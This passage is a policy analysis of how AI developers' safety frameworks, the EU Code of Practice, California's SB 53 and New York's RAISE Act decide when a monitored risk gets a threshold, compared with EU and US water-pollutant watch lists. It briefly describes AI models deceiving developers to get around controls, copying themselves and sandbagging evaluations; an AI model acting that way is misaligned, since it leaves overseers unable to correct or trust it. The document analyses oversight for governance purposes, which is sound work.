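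Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would tempt an employee to expose it. Both have a point, and outsiders lack the information to settle the matter. They will have the same trouble in January, when Amodei says the company may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", because the test is whether Anthropic's own leaders are satisfied.

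### What a binding trigger adds

The table sets the main steps of 2026 against the companies' voluntary frameworks.

| Step | Did a clause require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work below its new security standard | Yes, and the clause arguably required a full halt |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Probably not; the pause followed the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI strengthens safeguards before releasing Astra | Yes |
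| Anthropic publishes a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Not the threshold, which it judged uncrossed; a separate promise did |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 from general release | No |
| Anthropic pauses releases to improve its misuse classifiers | Possibly, if they guard against chemical or biological misuse |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Probably not |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capability research | No |

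Developers can be cautious without a binding trigger. The cases don't show how often a trigger changes what a developer does, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done with Astra if it had never defined a Critical level. The company was already tightening its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, and might have delayed Astra anyway.

The clearest benefit of a trigger is that the developer must decide whether a model has met it. OpenAI had to decide whether Astra was Critical, and it published its answer with the evidence. It does not have to make such a decision about whether a model can replicate itself, so it could have equally worrying results and never have to say what they meant.

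A precise rule also makes it possible to tell when a company has broken it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI's review of a Research Category is only "periodic", so nobody could show that it was three days late. Precision also helps employees. Both companies have channels for staff to report violations of the safety framework, but an employee alarmed by a monitored risk may have no violation to report.

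After missing an evaluation deadline, Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The reason is sensible and the breach was trivial, but the company resolved a conflict between its rule and its practice by loosening the rule, which a developer that writes its own thresholds can always do.

Triggers may also encourage a company to prepare. OpenAI outlined its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, and activated such safeguards for ChatGPT agent the following month. Amodei makes a similar point about government rules. He prefers blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards to limiting computing power, because blocking gives companies a reason to build safer technology. But the prospect of a halt did not lead OpenAI to write the missing Critical safeguards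 in advance.

The third premise is true of monitored categories, but it is nearly as true of thresholds. The same advisory group and executives at OpenAI decide whether a model has reached the Critical level and whether a Research Category deserves a threshold. OpenAI's embedded assessors, whose terms include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, may make those judgements harder to distort for either kind of risk. A threshold gives the assessors a definition to check OpenAI's decision against, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

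## Laws and deadlines that force a decision on a watched risk

Outside rules can limit a developer's choice of which risks get thresholds. The EU's code of practice for AI models limits it most, because a company that signs the code must define measurable levels for four named risks. Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but still let them choose which risks get thresholds.

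### Four risks that EU signatories must grade

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that come with advanced capabilities. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Yoshua Bengio and other experts, sets out one way to comply. Companies may comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission would begin enforcement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

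Every signatory must assess four risks, which an appendix reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu defines:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.
3. Cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
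4. Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of these, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier already reached. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and where necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

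If tiers do not suit a risk, the Code of Practice allows the company to define some other criterion for what is acceptable. This exception does not apply to any of the four named risks.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Each signatory starts from broad types of risk, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider examples such as damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. It then decides for itself which risks on its list are systemic, partly by asking whether they are specific to highly capable models and could spread widely. Any risk it identifies as systemic needs either tiers or another stated criterion. A signatory can therefore watch a risk without setting any limit only if it has concluded that the risk is not systemic. It must also report to the EU's AI Office on how it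 identified risks.

### OpenAI's monitored risks under the EU Code

Monitoring a risk without setting tiers does not satisfy the Code for any of the four named risks. One of these is manipulation, which OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers without tiers because the science is at an early stage. On a plain reading, the exception does not allow this. OpenAI may be relying on its right to comply in another way, or may have given the AI Office more than it has published. But a company that followed the Code strictly would need at least a provisional tier for manipulation.

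OpenAI's cyber tiers may have a gap as well. The highest tier closely matches the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*, a level its Astra model had reached by September. Since the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would need to add another. The rule is useful because it stops a company from running out of thresholds just as its models become most dangerous.

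The Code requires less for nuclear weapons. It treats all CBRN risks as one, so a company could perhaps comply with tiers that are mainly about biology. Secrecy would still be a weak reason to run no nuclear tests, because the Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of suitable methods. OpenAI's other four Research Categories fall largely under loss of control, which also needs only one set of tiers. The Code treats sandbagging separately, as a problem with testing, and requires signatories to use up-to-date methods to minimise the chance that a model deceives them during an evaluation.

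The main weakness is that each company writes its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. A company could set a tier so high that no model would reach it for years. It has to justify its choices to the AI Office, which gets the framework without redactions, but the public gets at most a summary. Even so, the Georgetown research centre CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". That is probably right for a monitored risk, because the company at least has to write down a level and defend it to someone outside.

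### What California requires of a framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

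The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes voter manipulation and, apparently, cyberattacks that a human hacker closely directs with a model's help.

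SB 53 probably allows a developer to monitor a risk without setting a threshold for it. The law requires developers to explain the thresholds they use, but it does not list risks that must have one. A regulator could argue that a developer can't manage nuclear risk, which the law includes in its definition of catastrophic risk, without saying when a model becomes dangerous. The developer could reply that it has described its approach, which is to keep studying the problem. A framework with no thresholds at all would be much harder to defend.

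Companies must report four main kinds of information:

- When they release a new frontier model, they publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.
- They report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
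- If they materially change their framework, they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's Research Category on undermining safeguards covers similar behaviour. OpenAI can therefore leave test results for that category out of a system card, but may have to report the same behaviour if it occurs outside such a test. The report goes to the state and is exempt from public records requests, so the public may learn of the incident only through an anonymised annual summary.

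SB 53's requirement that companies justify changes to their frameworks would make it harder to drop a threshold quietly, but it applies only to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework, which has its own tiered system. SB 53 therefore probably did not require Anthropic to explain why it removed the nuclear threshold from its voluntary policy.

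A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. One such fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties. It would barely change the company's decision in the earlier example, where holding back a model cost $500 million, though a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

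SB 53's penalty also gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises. A developer can be fined for failing to add safeguards it promised at a stated level, but it is much less exposed to fines if it promised only to "periodically review" a risk. The law therefore makes existing thresholds somewhat more binding but new ones slightly less attractive.

### New York's faster deadlines and larger fines

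New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's law. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles defining and assessing its thresholds, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. California's law omits "in detail" and refers to how a company "approaches" this. New York may therefore expect a fuller explanation, but its law does not name risks that need a threshold either, so a monitored category would probably be enough there too.

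New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has happened. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls this deadline a marked departure from California's. Large developers must also send summaries of risks from internal use every three months. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the original penalties were ten times as high.

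New York also creates an office that can issue further rules, including on reporting. The office could in principle ask companies to report more about the risks they monitor, but Wiley does not describe any power to require a threshold.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that might go further. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require "minimum standards" for large developers' frameworks. These standards could specify which risks need thresholds, which neither state does now.

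### Anthropic's fixed list of risks

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, would require developers to test their most capable models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. The list includes offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic had dropped from its own voluntary policy four months earlier, but leaves out manipulation, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons.

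The proposal sets the risk categories but not the thresholds. Instead, a developer would publish a report at least every six months on how much of each risk remains after safeguards. An independent evaluator, with access to the unredacted report and the developer's best models, would then publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the overall assessment.

Under one of several options Anthropic presents, if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the problem was fixed. To prevent overreach, the law might require the agency to go to court, or bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

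This would affect monitored risks more than SB 53 does. A company could still decline to say in advance what level of self-replication was too dangerous, but twice a year it would have to say whether its current models were too dangerous, and an independent evaluator would check. However, the company would make this judgement after building the model, and the evaluator would have no threshold written beforehand to apply.

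### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has proposed thresholds that would apply to every leading developer. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went further in a November 22 essay on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they better understand their models' behaviour.

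Lower perplexity means better prediction. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores are presumably logarithmic or otherwise adjusted, because ordinary perplexity cannot go below 1, the score of a model that predicts every piece of text with certainty.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but that the post doesn't specify the cutoff or the evidence needed to pass it.

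In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair today, since no model could yet fail the test. But the proposal improves on the Research Categories in one respect, because a developer that could not show that its safeguards worked would have to stop.

A limit on general capability would also avoid the problem of measuring each risk separately. It could require a developer to prove that it can monitor a model even if nobody knew how to test for self-replication. OpenAI already does something similar by requiring monitoring for any model at least as capable as Sol. But perplexity is a crude measure for this purpose. It mainly tracks the first stage of training, so it could miss dangerous skills a model learns later through reinforcement learning, and it cannot show which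 risk has grown.

None of these proposals would require a company to decide by a certain date whether a monitored risk should have a threshold. The Seoul commitments of 2024 didn't require this either, since they left each company to judge which risks were severe. Environmental law has more precedents for dealing with this problem.

### A four-year limit for water pollutants in Europe

Regulators often suspect that a chemical is harmful before they have enough data to limit it. In 2013, Directive 2013/39/EU created an EU watch list for such substances in rivers, lakes and coastal waters. Member states had to monitor each listed substance, and the European Commission had to update the list every two years. No substance could be monitored continuously under the list for more than four years. The first list could have at most ten substances or groups of substances.

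The first list, from March 2015, covered 17 substances in ten entries. They included the painkiller diclofenac, three hormones, three antibiotics and five neonicotinoid insecticides. The Commission removed diclofenac and four others in 2018, and the rest in 2020 as their four years ran out.

In October 2022, the Commission proposed EU-wide limits for 12 of the 17. This high proportion suggests that the monitoring produced useful evidence or that the Commission had chosen well what to monitor. But the four-year limit applied only to the monitoring. Diclofenac had been off the list for four years when the Commission made its proposal, and the European Parliament and member states took almost three more years to reach a provisional agreement, in September 2025. A time limit on monitoring can therefore end the study of a risk without producing a decision about it.

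### Five decisions every five years in the United States

Since 1996, the US Safe Drinking Water Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), every five years, to publish a list of unregulated contaminants and decide whether to regulate at least five of them. The EPA must regulate a contaminant if it may harm people's health, it occurs often enough at worrying levels, and regulating it offers a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk. After deciding to regulate, the EPA has two years to propose a limit and another 18 months to make it final, which it can extend by up to nine months.

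The law forces the EPA to make some decisions but lets it choose which contaminants to decide on. The first list, in 1998, had 60 entries, which would have taken 60 years to get through at five every five years. An agency in this position will tend to pick contaminants that are easy to decide on, and those often turn out not to matter much.

Between 2003 and 2021, the EPA made 33 final decisions under this process and chose not to regulate in 30 of them. The three exceptions were perchlorate in 2011 and the industrial chemicals PFOA and PFOS in 2021. In April 2024, the EPA set enforceable limits for PFOA, PFOS and several related chemicals. The following year, it announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS and rescind the others.

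A low rate of regulation can be appropriate. If a chemical rarely occurs in drinking water, the EPA is right not to regulate it, and that decision frees the agency to study something else. The EPA also has to publish its reasons, so others can check whether it dropped a contaminant because the chemical was harmless or because nobody had studied it enough. Anthropic published no such finding when it stopped listing cyber operations.

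Perchlorate shows how a difficult case can drag on. It is an ingredient of rocket fuel that can interfere with the thyroid.

| Year | What happened to perchlorate |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The EPA puts it on the first list |
| 2008 | The EPA makes a preliminary decision not to regulate it |
| 2011 | The EPA reverses this and decides to regulate it |
| 2014 | The legal deadline for a final limit passes |
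| 2016 | The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sues over the delay |
| 2019 | The EPA proposes a limit |
| 2020 | The EPA withdraws its decision to regulate |
| 2023 | A federal appeals court rules that it had no power to withdraw |
| 2026 | The EPA proposes a limit again |
| 2027 | A final limit is due in May under a court-approved settlement |

The EPA took 13 years to decide to regulate, and if it meets the 2027 deadline, the limit will have taken 29. Before 2011, the agency could work on other contaminants and still meet its quota. After that, it had a specific duty, so an outside group could sue when the agency missed the deadline. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue, and California likewise leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

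### Where the comparison with AI fails

The water lists are only an analogy. A chemical has a fixed structure, and a laboratory can measure how much of it a river contains, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to escape human control. Unlike a chemical, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

AI also changes much faster. If METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months held for five years, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow roughly 100,000-fold (2^(60/3.6)). Few people would trust the trend that far, but a five-year cycle is plainly too slow for AI. Even in one year, the same rate would produce a tenfold increase.

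The most important difference is that public agencies choose which water pollutants to watch, while AI developers write their own lists of risks. A polluter cannot take its own chemical off the list, but if a law required AI developers to decide within a year on every risk they listed, they could avoid the duty by listing fewer. A developer that studied self-replication openly would be worse off than one that ignored it. A deadline would therefore work best with a fixed list like those in the EU Code or Anthropic's proposal.

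The way these rules affect delay does carry over to AI. The EU limited how long each substance could be studied but did not require a decision at the end, while the US required decisions without specifying which substances they had to cover. An AI rule could combine the two approaches by setting a decision deadline for each listed risk.

### Four features that force a decision

The water lists and AI rules differ in four ways that affect how long a decision on a risk can be delayed: whether there is a deadline, who has to decide, whether they must publish their reasons, and what happens if they do nothing.

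| Scheme | Deadline | Who decides | Published reasons | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Research Categories | None | OpenAI's leadership | Not required | Study continues |
| EU Code, four named risks | Before release of a model | The developer | Summary at most; full account goes to the AI Office | The model may not go ahead |
| California's SB 53 | None for a given risk | The developer | Required for material changes to the framework | The risk stays without a threshold |
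| Anthropic's June proposal | Every six months, on the level of risk | The developer, with an independent review | Required | An agency may be able to act |
| OpenAI's November proposal | On reaching each shared threshold | Not specified | Not specified | Progress stops |
| EU water watch list | Four years, for monitoring only | The Commission, then lawmakers | Required | The substance leaves the list |
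| US drinking-water list | Five decisions every five years | The EPA | Required | The substance stays unregulated |

The default, meaning what happens when nobody acts, is probably the most important of the four. If a risk stays without a threshold by default, anyone who prefers that outcome only has to wait. Perchlorate stayed unregulated through every missed deadline. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a company can't proceed with a model until it has judged the risk acceptable, so delay hurts the company rather than the public.

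OpenAI could apply all four features to self-replication without much new science, because its framework already describes the dangerous capability in some detail. The company could promise that within six months, or before its next frontier release if that came sooner, its chief executive would either adopt a threshold or publish the reasons for not adopting one. If the deadline passed without a decision, the existing description would become the threshold, and any model that met it would need safeguards approved by the Safety Advisory Group before release.

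If OpenAI objected to having a rough description turned into a rule, it could replace the description with a better one before or after the deadline. It could also decide against a threshold if it explained why. A company could abuse that option by publishing the same excuse every six months, so a second refusal should perhaps require new evidence or an outside assessor's agreement. Even a weak excuse would be more informative than giving no reason, as happens now, because other researchers could test whether it was true.
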